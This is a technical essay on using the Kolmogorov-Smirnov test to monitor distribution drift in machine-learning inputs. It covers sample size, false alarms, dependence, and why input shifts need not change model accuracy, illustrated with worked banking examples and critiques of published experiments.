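*Deep Neural Networks based Meta-Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Sohail, Ayisha and colleagues, 2023) uses the KS test to compare the training and test parts of NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network connections labelled as normal or attacks. It reports D = 0.0128 with a p-value of 6.82 × 10^−280 and concludes that the two distributions differ significantly.

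We can calculate the effective sample size from D and p. Solving p ≈ 2 exp(−2λ²) gives λ ≈ 17.9. Since λ is D times the square root of the effective sample size, that size is about 1.96 million.

NSL-KDD is much smaller. Its standard files contain about 126,000 training records and 22,500 test records, so a test of one feature would have an effective sample size of about 19,000. The same gap of 0.0128 would give a p-value of about 0.004. An effective sample size of two million would require about 100 numbers from each record. The records have 41 features, which Sohail and colleagues expand to 121 columns by converting categories into yes-or-no indicators. They give neither sample size when describing the test, but they probably pooled the values from most or all of these columns into one training list and one test list.

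A p-value from pooled columns means very little. The numbers from one record depend on one another, so there are far fewer than two million independent observations. Most indicators are zero, which creates a huge number of ties. Pooling also mixes quantities as different as durations and error rates. A rise in one feature can cancel a fall in another, so the small pooled distance is no evidence that the shift is minor, and the test set includes seven attack types absent from the training data.

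### Simulations by two vendors

Two companies that sell monitoring software have published simulations of the effect of sample size. Evidently AI's *Which test is the best?* (2022) used three numeric features from public datasets, each with at least 500,000 observations. One had several peaks, one had a long right tail and one had outliers. Evidently drew two samples of equal size and increased every value in one by 0.5% of the feature's mean. It repeated this 100 times for each sample size from 1,000 to 1,000,000, with α = 0.05.

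The KS test detected the 0.5% shift once the samples had more than about 100,000 observations. In a second experiment with samples of 100,000, a shift of 1% brought the p-value close to zero. When only a fifth of the observations changed, a shift of 5% had the same effect. The population stability index, with an alarm level of 0.1, did not detect the 0.5% shift at any sample size, and with 100,000 observations it detected only shifts above 10%.

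The figure of 100,000 does not apply to every feature. If a feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a shift of 0.5% of the mean is 0.05 standard deviations, and samples of about 10,000 can be enough to detect it. If the standard deviation is 100, the same shift is only 0.005 standard deviations, and each sample needs nearly a million observations. Repeated values matter even more. If a tenth of all payments are exactly 10 euros, adding five cents to every payment creates a gap of at least 0.1, which is significant even in fairly small samples. Although Evidently calls the KS test "too sensitive" for large datasets, it did not train a model or measure accuracy, so its experiment can't show which detected shifts were harmless.

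NannyML's *Data Drift Detection for Continuous Variables* set the more demanding goal of measuring a shift as well as detecting it. NannyML compared a reference sample of 10,000 values from a normal distribution with two "production" samples, one from the same distribution and one with its mean shifted by 0.2 standard deviations. A run succeeded only if the test raised no alarm for the unchanged sample, raised one for the shifted sample, and estimated D to within 10% of its true value. NannyML did 100 runs at each production sample size, and runs with small samples often failed.

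Most of the difficulty comes from the third condition. The true D for this shift is about 0.08. With 1,000 production values the threshold is 0.045, so the test detects the shift at least 98% of the time. But the estimate of D varies by about 0.017 between samples, so it falls within 10% of the true value in fewer than half the runs. A team can therefore be nearly certain that a feature has shifted but know only roughly by how much.

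### False alarms from repeated testing

Large samples lead to many alarms about real but tiny shifts. Repeated testing leads to alarms when nothing has changed. Sample size doesn't affect how often these false alarms occur, because a valid test at α = 0.05 has a 5% false-alarm rate whether it uses a hundred payments or a million. Running more tests does make them more likely. The chance of at least one false alarm a day rises from 92% with 50 independent features to 99.4% with 100.

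False alarms can also come in runs, because every day's window is compared with the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually few large payments, each new day will seem to have too many. The effect is strongest when the reference sample is no larger than the daily window, and nearly disappears when the reference sample is much larger.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days of monitoring, using Adult Income, a set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Each day, Singh drew a random batch from the reference distribution and compared it with a fixed reference sample, so every alarm was false. Singh tested five detectors on batches of 50 to 500 records, running each combination with five random seeds.

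The KS test raised an alarm on an average of 0 to 0.4 of the 30 days. This is suspiciously low, though the paper presents it as evidence that the test is a reliable default. A single test at the 5% level should give 1.5 alarm days, and fourteen independent tests without a correction should give about 15. Across all ten batch sizes, Singh's results include 11 alarm days out of 1,500, or 0.7%, when even a single test should have produced about 75.

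Some details of the correction for multiple tests are also inconsistent. Singh gives the Bonferroni level as 0.05/14 ≈ 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036, and 0.007 would be right for seven features. Singh also reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results are identical with and without it for all three detectors that used it. Two of those detectors compare all the features together, so they don't need a correction for the number of features.

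The paper does not explain how 14 separate KS tests were combined into one daily alarm. The software may have already applied a correction to the results that Singh labels "standard". Singh also converted categories such as occupation into whole numbers, which creates ties. Ties inflate KS p-values, so they probably reduced the number of false alarms too. A team that tests many continuous features without a correction should expect far more false alarms than Singh found.

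The same experiment shows that the population stability index also depends on sample size, giving false alarms when batches are small. With an alarm level of 0.2, it gave one on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on almost none with batches of 250 or more. In a small batch, the proportions in each bin vary a great deal by chance. With ten bins, an unchanged feature has an average index of about 0.18 in batches of 50 and about 0.02 in batches of 500.

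### Observations that depend on one another

Dependence between observations makes p-values too small. For example, a logging error might record every payment twice. The cumulative curves and D would stay the same, but each sample would appear to be twice as large. With 5,000 distinct payments in each sample, a D of 0.02 has a p-value of 0.27. After the duplication, each sample has 10,000 records and the p-value falls to 0.04, although the bank has no new information.

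Ordinary data, such as repeated payments by one customer or consecutive sensor readings, contain weaker forms of the same problem. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, studied this for daily temperatures. The lag-1 autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between each observation and the next. A common correction in climate science replaces the sample size n with

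n_eff = n (1 − r)/(1 + r).

If r is 0.6, for example, 10,000 observations count as 2,500. For two such samples, the p-value of a gap of 0.02 rises from 0.04 to about 0.70.

Lanzante simulated pairs of samples from the same autocorrelated process to find the correct critical values, then counted how often the ordinary KS test was significant when the corrected one was not. This happened in about 30% to 50% of cases for strongly autocorrelated data, and in about 25% of cases when he compared adjacent 20-year periods of daily temperatures from Central Park in New York. For monthly averages, which are nearly independent from year to year, the rate was close to zero.

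Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the false-alarm rate caused by autocorrelation. Lanzante found that the correct critical values of λ were essentially the same for samples of 10 and of 10,000. If autocorrelation raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, the rate will still be about 30% with ten times as many observations.

The formula for n_eff is only a rough correction. It was developed for comparing means, and in Lanzante's tests it overcorrected, missing 5% to 10% of the significant differences in the simulated data and about 15% in the temperatures. It can also make almost no correction when observations depend on one another without being correlated. In financial markets, large price movements tend to follow large ones, but a rise is about as likely as a fall, so the correlation between successive returns, r, is close to zero. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011),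 in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, simulated 350 series of this kind, each with 2,500 dates, and compared them with the distribution that had generated them. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the standard KS test gave values that were "much too small", and the formula would have changed them very little because r was near zero.

*Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) describes ignoring serial dependence as a common misuse of the KS test. It cites, as an example, a study of high-performance computers that used the two-sample version without describing any adjustment for dependence.

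*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), which ran KS tests on language models' uncertainty at each generated token, did check for dependence. The median lag-1 autocorrelation across 18,705 generated sequences was only 0.061, which reduces the effective sample size by about 11%. The autocorrelation exceeded 0.3 in absolute value in about 16% of sequences, and a value of 0.3 reduces the effective sample size by 46%. The KS test's critical values are the same for every continuous distribution only if the observations are independent, so the paper is mistaken when it states that the test still controls false alarms because it is distribution-free. The resulting error is small for most of these sequences, but Lanzante's results show that it can be severe when dependence is strong.

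Dependence can be hard to distinguish from real but tiny shifts. Suppose the weather, paydays and sales move the average log payment up or down by about 0.05 standard deviations each day, with no lasting trend. All payments on one day share that day's movement, so they are not independent draws from the bank's long-run distribution. A bank that compares 100,000 payments a day with a reference sample covering several months would get an alarm on most days, because each day differs from the long-run average, even though these differences are normal daily variation.

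### Small windows miss large shifts

When samples are small, the KS test can fail to detect shifts that are large enough to see on a graph. In the second experiment in Singh's study, people's ages gradually increased over ten days by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. With 200 records a day, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days for the 20-year shift but on only 30% for the 5-year shift.

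The slow onset explains much of that difference. If ages rose evenly over the ten days, the 20-year shift added two years a day, and the test first detected it after two days on average. The 5-year shift added half a year a day, and the test took 7.4 days to detect it. In all four cases, the first alarm came when the average age had risen by roughly three to four years. With 200 records a day, the test usually missed smaller changes.

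Correcting for many features makes small windows even less sensitive. Suppose a clinic sees 25 patients a day and tests 50 features daily, each at a Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.001. If one normally distributed measurement, such as blood pressure, rises by half a standard deviation, even the most powerful test for such a rise, with unlimited reference data, would detect it on only about 28% of days. The KS test cannot do better. A bank that also tested 50 features at this level, but with 100,000 independent payments in each sample, would almost never miss a shift one-tenth as large.

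## Why accuracy can stay the same when inputs change

Whether a shift in payments makes the bank's model less accurate depends on how often the model errs on each kind of payment, which the KS test does not use. If it errs more often on travel payments than on grocery payments, a shift from groceries to travel will make it less accurate, and the reverse shift will make it more accurate. Under covariate shift, a short calculation gives the exact change.

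### The change in error is a covariance

The conditional error r(x) is the probability that the model is wrong on an input x. It can be well above zero even for the best possible model, because payments that look identical are sometimes fraudulent and sometimes genuine. Let P be the distribution of reference inputs, with density p, and Q the distribution of current inputs, with density q. The error rate is the average of r(x) over the inputs, which is E_P[r(X)] on the reference data and E_Q[r(X)] on the current data.

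Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and the bank has not retrained its model, so r(x) is the same function before and after. Only the frequency of each input changes. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures that change: it is 2 for an input that has become twice as common and 0.5 for one that has become half as common. Multiplying by w(x) turns an average over P into an average over Q, so

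E_Q[r(X)] − E_P[r(X)] = E_P[w(X) r(X)] − E_P[r(X)] = E_P[(w(X) − 1) r(X)].

The average of w(X) over the reference data is 1, because q integrates to 1. The right-hand side is therefore a covariance:

change in error rate = Cov_P(w(X), r(X)).

Accuracy falls only if the model errs more often, on balance, on the inputs that have become more common than on those that have become less common. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) weights examples by how much more or less common they would become, to estimate a model's loss after a hypothetical shift from training data alone.

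A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The variance of w under P is a known measure of the distance between two distributions, the χ²-distance, which Gibbs and Su (2002) define in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. The change in error is thus

correlation of w and r × √(χ²-distance) × standard deviation of r.

A test on the inputs gives information only about the middle factor. If either of the other two factors is zero, accuracy stays the same no matter how large the shift is.

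The formula requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q gives zero probability to any set of inputs that has zero probability under P. Where this fails, the density ratio does not exist and the reference labels contain no information about the model's errors. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the label is positive when two features have the same sign. In the reference data the first feature is always negative, so a linear model can classify every input correctly using only the sign of the second. If the first feature then becomes always positive, every prediction is wrong, even though the labelling rule has not changed.

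### Shifts that help, hurt or cancel out

Suppose the bank's model errs on 1% of grocery payments, 3% of online payments and 8% of travel payments. Its overall error rate depends on the mix:

| Mix of payments | Grocery | Online | Travel | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.30% |
| More travel | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.00% |
| Less travel | 65% | 30% | 5% | 1.95% |
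| Less online shopping, more of the rest | 70% | 16% | 14% | 2.30% |

The fall in travel makes the model more accurate. The fall in online shopping is the largest of the three shifts, with 14% of payments changing category. It doesn't change the error rate, because the extra errors on travel payments exactly offset the errors avoided on other payments. With 1,000 payments in each sample, a test on the category proportions would be highly significant.

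If the model misclassified 2.3% of every kind of payment, no change in the mix could affect its accuracy, because the covariance between w and a constant error rate is zero for every w. Few real models have such even error rates, but the more even they are, the less covariate shift can reduce accuracy.

A shift can also be harmless because it affects a feature unrelated to the model's errors, like the random noise mentioned earlier. Suppose the distribution of a feature Z changes, but the other features keep the same distribution at each value of Z. Then w depends only on Z, and the covariance is zero if the average error is the same at every value of Z.

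A shift in Z can reduce accuracy even if the model ignores Z. Suppose a fraud model does not use account age, and misclassifies 2% of payments from old accounts and 6% of payments from new ones. If new accounts grow from 10% to 30% of payments, the error rate rises from 2.4% to 3.2%. A team that stops monitoring every feature its model doesn't use would miss this shift.

We also should not expect gains and losses to cancel by luck. A model usually makes more errors where it had few training examples, and a shift towards unfamiliar inputs raises w there, so w and r will often be positively correlated. Hinder and colleagues tested this with eight types of model on eleven datasets. They used a random decision tree to divide the inputs into regions, so that training and test inputs had different distributions while P(Y|X) stayed the same. Accuracy fell significantly in every combination of model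 and dataset except two, where the results were inconclusive. Because they repeated the experiment 1,000 times, even a small average fall would have been significant, but the direction of the change was very consistent.

The effect also depends on the direction of the shift. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Its loss fell slightly when doctors ordered a few more tests, rose when they ordered many more, and rose faster when they ordered fewer. This is not pure covariate shift, because a change in testing policy also changes what an ordered test implies about the patient. In a second experiment, on artificial images of faces, Thams and colleagues searched for the most damaging shift of a given size in attributes such as baldness and lipstick. A typical shift found this way lowered a gender classifier's accuracy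 from 91.2% to 87.4%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered it as much.

### The same shift with two models

Suppose the only feature, X, has a standard normal distribution, and the probability that the label is 1 is

P(Y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

The best possible classifier, sign(x), predicts 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative. Its conditional error is r(x) = 1/(1 + exp(2|x|)), which is 50% at zero, 12% at ±1, and 2% at ±2. Averaged over the standard normal distribution, the error rate is 22.2%.

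Now the mean of X rises by δ standard deviations. For a shift of this kind, Thams and colleagues approximate the change in loss by

δ Cov(r, X) + (δ²/2) Cov(r, X²).

The first covariance is zero because the classifier errs equally often at x and −x. The second is negative, about −0.151, because errors are rarer far from zero. With δ = 0.05, the error rate changes by 0.00125 × (−0.151), so it falls by about 0.02 percentage points, from 22.20% to 22.18%. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the typical p-value for this shift is about 10^−17, even though the classifier becomes very slightly more accurate.

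Another model might err on 12% of inputs below zero and 32% of inputs above zero, perhaps because its training data included few high values. The rise of 0.05 moves the share of inputs above zero from 50% to 52%, so this model's error rate increases by 0.4 percentage points. That is about twenty times the change for sign(x), and in the opposite direction.

| Rise in the mean | KS distance | Error of sign(x) | Error of the model that is worse above zero |
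|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.20% | 22.0% |
| 0.05 SD | 0.02 | 22.18% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 SD | 0.20 | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| 1 SD | 0.38 | 15.9% | 28.8% |

In each row, both models receive the same inputs, so the KS test gives the same D and p-value for both. If the shift were reversed, so that the reference data had a mean of 1 and the current data a mean of 0, D would still be 0.38, but the error of sign(x) would rise from 15.9% to 22.2%. No symmetric measure of distance between inputs can distinguish a shift that lowers error from one that raises it.

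### How much accuracy a shift can cost

Distance does limit the possible damage. The change in error can also be written as

∫ r(x) (q(x) − p(x)) dx.

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this is largest if the model is always wrong on inputs that have become more common and always right on the rest. The integral then equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It follows that

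|change in error rate| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If r(x) varies only between a and b, we can multiply the bound by b − a. For the model that is worse above zero, r(x) has a range of 0.2, so with a total variation distance of 0.02, accuracy can change by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is almost exactly the change that occurs.

The KS distance, D, and total variation are each the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) sets out, total variation considers every event, while D considers only half-lines, events of the form "X is at most x", so D never exceeds total variation. The two are equal when only the mean of a normal distribution changes, because the densities cross once, halfway between the two means, and the inputs that became more common form a half-line.

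For such a shift, D = 0.02 means that accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points, provided that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the other features keep the same distribution for each value of the shifted one. The bank should also allow for sampling error, because with 100,000 payments in each sample, an observed D of 0.02 could come from a true distance of about 0.026.

Two percentage points may be a lot for a model with a 2.3% error rate, and the bound is even weaker when errors have unequal costs. Gibbs and Su note that total variation limits how much the expected value of any bounded loss can change, but the limit is proportional to the loss's range. Suppose fraud makes up 1% of payments, and a model catches 80% of fraud and blocks 1% of genuine payments. At the bank's costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 1 for a blocked genuine payment, the model's risk is about 0.21 per payment. With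 a total variation distance of 0.02, the bound allows that risk to rise by up to 2, nearly ten times its current level.

### Why a small KS distance is not a guarantee

Total variation distance can be far larger than D. Gibbs and Su give the example of a binomial variable, such as the number of heads in n coin tosses, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. As n grows, its cumulative curve approaches the normal curve and D tends to zero, but the total variation distance is always 1, because the binomial variable takes only a finite set of values and a normal variable has probability zero of equaling any of them.

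Something similar could happen with payments. Suppose 1% of payments are for a whole number of euros. The bank's model is wrong about half of these, because it has seen few of them, and about 2% of the others. Then half of all payments become whole amounts, while each one-euro range, such as 20.00 to 20.99, keeps the same share of payments. The model's overall error rate rises from about 2.5% to 26%. If no one-euro range contains more than 2% of payments, the cumulative curves before and after the change are never more than 0.01 apart, and a KS test with 10,000 payments in each sample would usually miss the change.

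Accuracy can also fall when the relationship between amount and time of day changes, even if both features' KS distances remain zero. Suppose half of all payments are large and half occur at night. In the reference sample, 95% are either large daytime payments or small night-time ones, and the model errs on 1% of these. It errs on 30% of the rest. If amount and time of day become independent, half of all payments fall into the combinations that were rare in the reference sample, and the error rate rises from about 2.5% to 15.5%.

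*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which only the correlation between features changed. Feature-by-feature KS tests performed close to chance, but kernel-based tests did not. A possible remedy is to test random combinations of the features, but the 2023 survey by Hinder and colleagues reports that this does not work well in practice.

Small shifts in many features can also add up. If 100 independent normal features each rise by 0.05 standard deviations, each has a D of only 0.02. Together, they shift the joint distribution by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 standard deviations in one direction, and the total variation distance is about 0.20. A model could therefore lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

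The bank can't simply compute the total variation distance for all its features instead, because that distance is hard to estimate when variables are continuous or numerous. Maia Polo and colleagues use a different divergence for this reason.

### The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known theory of how distance affects accuracy comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier trained on data from a source distribution and used on a target distribution. Their first theorem is

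target error ≤ source error + d₁ + difference between the labelling rules,

where d₁ is twice the total variation distance. Under covariate shift the last term is zero, and the bound allows twice as large an increase as the one derived above.

Ben-David and colleagues find d₁ unsatisfactory because no one can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions and because it includes events irrelevant to the classifier. They replace it with the H-divergence, where H is a set of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For each classifier in H, take the set of inputs it labels as 1 and compare that set's probability under the two distributions. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference. If H contains only thresholds on one feature, these sets are half-lines and the H-divergence is exactly 2D. The KS distance therefore determines the divergence used in this theory,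 but only for very simple models.

The second theorem uses the sets on which two classifiers in H disagree:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + sampling term + λ.

Here d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any one of those sets, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H achieves. When λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, so a low source error does not guarantee a low target error.

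For sign(x) and the shift of 0.05 standard deviations, the source error in the theorem is 22.2%. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the shift changes no interval's probability by more than 0.02. The best threshold for both distributions is essentially sign(x), so λ is about 44.4%. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds about 7 percentage points. The theorem's upper bound on the target error is therefore about 75%, while the actual target error is 22.18%.

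The bound is correct, but it gives an upper limit on the error rather than a forecast of it. Hinder and colleagues make the same criticism in their 2022 paper. They argue that such bounds describe the worst possible outcome, which is unlikely in practice, and that the distance can be large even if the drift does not affect the decision boundary. The bank would also need labels from the target distribution to calculate λ, and with enough labels it could measure the error directly.

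### When the relation between input and label changes

Without the assumption of covariate shift, the conditional error can change as well. Write r_P(x) for its old value and r_Q(x) for its new one. The change in error rate is then

Cov_P(w, r_P) + E_Q[r_Q(X) − r_P(X)].

The second term is the effect of concept shift. If the inputs have not changed, w is 1 everywhere and the first term is zero, but the second can take any value that the error rates allow. Suppose the labels in the sign(x) example are reversed, so that P(Y = 1 | x) becomes 1/(1 + exp(2x)). The error rate rises from 22.2% to 77.8%, but the true KS distance between the old and new inputs is zero.

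A less drastic concept shift can be harder to repair. If the probability changes to 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the feature predicts the label less well, and the error rate rises to 32.5%. The best classifier is still sign(x), so retraining on the same feature would not reduce the error. Hinder and colleagues use this kind of noise change to show that a model's loss can change while the best model stays the same.

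The two terms can also have opposite signs, so a harmful concept shift may go unnoticed for a while if the bank is also receiving easier payments. A change in the inputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. For this reason, Solozobov treats feature-drift monitoring as evidence about whether a model's data are still representative, but not about whether its decisions are still reliable.

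With some labelled data from Q, the bank could estimate how much each kind of shift contributes. The difficulty is that r_P is unknown for inputs absent from the reference data, and r_Q for inputs absent from the current data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this with a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. They split the change in loss into three parts:

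1. The effect of moving from P to S under the old relation between input and label, which is large when hard but familiar inputs become more common.
2. The effect of replacing the old relation with the new one on the inputs in S.
3. The effect of moving from S to Q under the new relation, which is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In one example from Cai and colleagues, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more people from groups whose employment was already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, improving the model may require new labels or additional features. A KS test could be significant in either case.

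### What a stable error rate can hide

Accuracy can stay the same while a model's probabilities become less trustworthy. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the true rates, so that 20% of the payments it gives a 20% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Suppose the bank sends suspicious payments to a second model, which is calibrated and gives half of them a probability of 20% and the other half 80%. It classifies the first half as genuine and the second half as fraud, so it is wrong 20% of the time. If the true rates fall to 10% and 70%, it is wrong on 10% of the first half and 30% of the second. The error rate is still 20%, but the model now overestimates the probability of fraud by ten percentage points in both halves. If the bank uses these probabilities to decide how much money to set aside for losses, it will set aside too much.

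Average accuracy can also hide a decline for a small group. Suppose new customers make 10% of payments, and the model errs on 4% of their payments and 2% of those by established customers, for an overall error rate of 2.2%. If the error rate rises to 13% for new customers and falls to 1% for established ones, the overall rate is still 2.2%. By the definition of harm used so far, this shift is harmless, although the error rate for new customers has more than tripled.

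## Controlled experiments on detected shifts and accuracy

A shift can raise a model's accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which inputs the model gets wrong. To measure the effect on real models, researchers deliberately alter labelled data or choose two datasets that differ in a known way. They can then compare the KS test result with the model's actual errors.

### Artificial shifts in digits and photographs

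In the best-known experiment of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues trained a neural network to classify the images in each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They kept 10,000 images as a reference sample and altered another 10,000 in ten ways, usually changing 10%, 50% or all of them. They then ran KS tests with a Bonferroni correction at α = 0.05 on between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered sample, and repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data.

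The KS tests worked best on the classifier's output probabilities, the method known as black-box shift detection. Averaged over all the shifts, they detected 19% with 10 images and 79% with 10,000. On the raw pixels, the figures were 3% and 72%, and on principal components 11% and 63%. Detection rates for the output probabilities varied widely with the kind of change:

| Change to the images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
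|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotations, movements and enlargements | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium ones | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large ones | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Tiny changes computed to mislead the classifier | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium rotations etc., plus removal | 93% | 100% | 100% |
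| Only one class left, with medium rotations etc. | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The small rotations, movements and enlargements had the same effect on accuracy, if any, whether the researchers tested 10 images and never detected the change or tested 10,000 and detected it in 93% of runs.

Some of the detected shifts did reduce accuracy. The medium changes rotated images by up to 40 degrees, moved them by up to a fifth of their width or height, and enlarged them by up to a fifth. On MNIST, the classifier lost more accuracy as these changes affected more images, and most versions of the test detected the shift.

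Removing images from one class is a label shift, and it can barely reduce a good classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ten equally common digits, and all the zeros are removed. Even if none of its errors were on zeros, they would make up 1.1% of the remaining images, so accuracy would fall only to 98.9%.

### Two significant but harmless shifts

COIL-100 is a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. Rabanser and colleagues used images from angles of 0 to 175 degrees as the reference data and images from 180 to 355 degrees as the current data. The tests detected this shift, and they correctly found none when the researchers shuffled all the angles together. The shift did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, perhaps because many objects look much the same from the front and the back.

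The stated sample sizes raise a doubt about this result. Rabanser and colleagues report 2,400 images each for training, validation and testing, or 7,200 in all. The photographs were taken every five degrees, so each half of the circle has 3,600, but training and validation together need 4,800. Either the sizes are wrong or the training and validation data included some photographs from the second half of the circle, which could have made the classifier's task easier.

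The other case involves no deliberate change. MNIST comes divided into training and test images, supposedly at random, but the tests found a shift between them. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes' raw pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10^−10, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10^−5, which is roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels.

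With about 5,000 training sixes and 1,000 test sixes, the p-value corresponds to a KS distance of about 0.12 for at least one pixel. That is a substantial difference in how dark the pixel tends to be, so the shift is not significant merely because the sample is large. However, a six is still easy to recognise when it leans a little less, and Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift harmless.

### Labelling the most unusual images

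They based that judgement on a heuristic that needs only a few labels:

1. Train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell reference images from current ones, using half of each set.
2. Apply it to the other half and pick the current images that it most confidently identifies as current.
3. Have a person label these images, and compare the labels with the monitored model's predictions.
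4. Treat the shift as harmful if the model's accuracy on them is below a limit chosen by the user.

Rabanser and colleagues found that this approximated accuracy on the shifted data well, with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. They concede that having someone who can supply correct labels on request is a strong assumption. To label the bank's payments, an investigator would have to contact cardholders.

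The heuristic measures errors on the inputs where the density ratio w is largest, which may be only a small part of the current window. Suppose a model errs on 2% of ordinary payments and 40% of a new kind. If the new kind makes up 1% of payments, the overall error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.4%. But the domain classifier would pick out the new payments, so the model would seem to be only 60% accurate. A good result is more informative, because if a model does well even on the inputs that have changed most, covariate shift has probably not harmed it.

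The heuristic could miss a concept shift among familiar inputs, because the domain classifier would be unlikely to select them. A random sample of current inputs would include them in proportion to their frequency, but detecting a rare failure this way might require many more labels.

### Traffic lights and a distance of 0.02

Tonguz and Taschin (2025) report in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* that a small KS distance can accompany a large loss of performance. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to train an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated crossing. The training data came from a real crossing in Orem, Utah, where sensors had counted 3,978 vehicles between 7 and 8 one morning. At a KS distance of 0.02, travel time rose by about 50% according to the abstract and by 42% according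 to the detailed results.

This distance is not the KS distance. Tonguz and Taschin sort vehicles into eight phases, which are groups of movements through the crossing, and compute

max_i |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|,

the largest change in any single phase's share of the traffic. The KS distance compares running totals instead. Suppose four phases each have 25% of the traffic, and the shares change to 27%, 27%, 23% and 23%. The formula gives 0.02, but after two phases the running totals are 54% and 50%, so the KS distance is 0.04. If we renumber the phases so that the new shares are 27%, 23%, 27% and 23%, the KS distance falls to 0.02. Because phases have no natural order, it makes sense to use a measure that does not depend on their numbering. But the result is not comparable with a KS distance of 0.02 between payment amounts.

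It also understates how much the traffic changed. Tonguz and Taschin calculate that the changes in the eight shares add up to about 12% at a distance of 0.02. About 6% of vehicles therefore moved to a different phase, which gives a total variation distance of about 0.06.

The scale of the distances is uncertain too. The main experiment used seven mixes of traffic, and the text gives their distances as 0 to 0.6, but an appendix gives distances of up to 0.12. Throughput, the share of scheduled vehicles that get through the crossing within the hour, reportedly falls by 3.7% for each 0.02 of distance. At that rate, a distance of 0.6 would mean a loss of more than 100%, so the smaller scale is more plausible. If the larger scale is right, the 42% increase occurred at a distance of 0.1.

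Traffic volume affects the results as well. In a comparison of four real hours, both the mix and the number of vehicles changed:

| Hour | Distance from training hour | Throughput | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

Travel time doubles between the last two rows, although the distance hardly changes. Tonguz and Taschin therefore varied the mix and the volume separately in simulation. With the volume fixed, throughput fell as the distance grew. With the mix fixed, throughput was highest near the training volume of about 4,000 vehicles and fell above and below it. Across 91 combinations, adding 500 vehicles increased travel time by 76%, while increasing the distance by 0.02 increased it by 42%.

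These experiments separate the effect of the traffic mix from that of volume. They do not establish whether the agent did worse because it was poorly prepared for the new mix or because that mix is harder to control, because Tonguz and Taschin do not report how an agent trained on it would have performed. Some mixes may be slower under any control, and near a crossing's capacity a small loss of efficiency can produce long queues. Their proposal to stop using the agent at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles, might suit this crossing, but it cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

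### A failure with unchanged inputs

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a classifier lost accuracy because the simulation changed the relation between inputs and labels. The classifier uses a survey of technology workers to predict whether a person has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. Its most important feature is whether the person says that mental health interferes with work. The researchers fitted a model of how the survey answers depend on one another and used it to generate artificial respondents. They then halved this feature's effect on seeking treatment over 20 steps, as might happen if employees turned to self-help.

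Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 70.2%. Each step had 500 respondents, and the KS p-values for the three most important features never fell below 0.24. The paper states that the p-values of all features stayed well above 0.05, but its detailed results show at least one of the 22 features with a p-value of 0.05 or less at nine of the 21 stages, counting the starting point.

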